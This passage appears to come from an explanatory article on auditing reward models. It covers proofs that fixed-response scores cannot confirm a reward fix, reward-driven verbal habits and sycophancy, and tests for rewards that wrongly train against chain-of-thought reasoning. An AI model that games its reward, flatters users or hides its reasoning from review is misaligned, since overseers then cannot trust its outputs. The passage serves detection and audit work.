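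Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction to the reward from one that moved the problem to another feature or lowered true quality. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the set. The difference appears only in the responses a policy produces after optimising the new reward. The researchers recommend testing with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) as well as in the feature the developers meant to correct. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked.

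All these tests start from a list of features, so they can miss a feature that nobody thought to include. OpenAI's first check of verbal habits after the launch of GPT-5.1 included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had come across the words and asked for them to be included. The company connected them to a reward months later, after users and employees had noticed many more uses of them. A developer could compute the uplift for every word in the vocabulary, but with 50,000 words and a 1-in-20 false alarm threshold, about 2,500 would stand out by chance. The search would also miss habits that don't depend on particular words, such as an overfamiliar tone.

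Auditors can find some errors without naming a feature, by checking what information a reward receives. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests reading 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward. If 8 percent of inputs contain reasoning that shouldn't be there, the chance of seeing it in at least one example is over 99.9 percent. If 0.3 percent do, the chance is 26 percent. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01 percent of the samples, so the chance of seeing it this way would be at most 1 percent.

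The article also proposes a test that software can run on far more samples. The test changes only the reasoning in a finished response and computes the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reward depends on the reasoning, whatever feature is responsible. But the test can reveal only features that occur in the responses it samples. For the remark that appears in 15 of every million samples, testing 10,000 random samples would have about a 14 percent chance of including at least one example.
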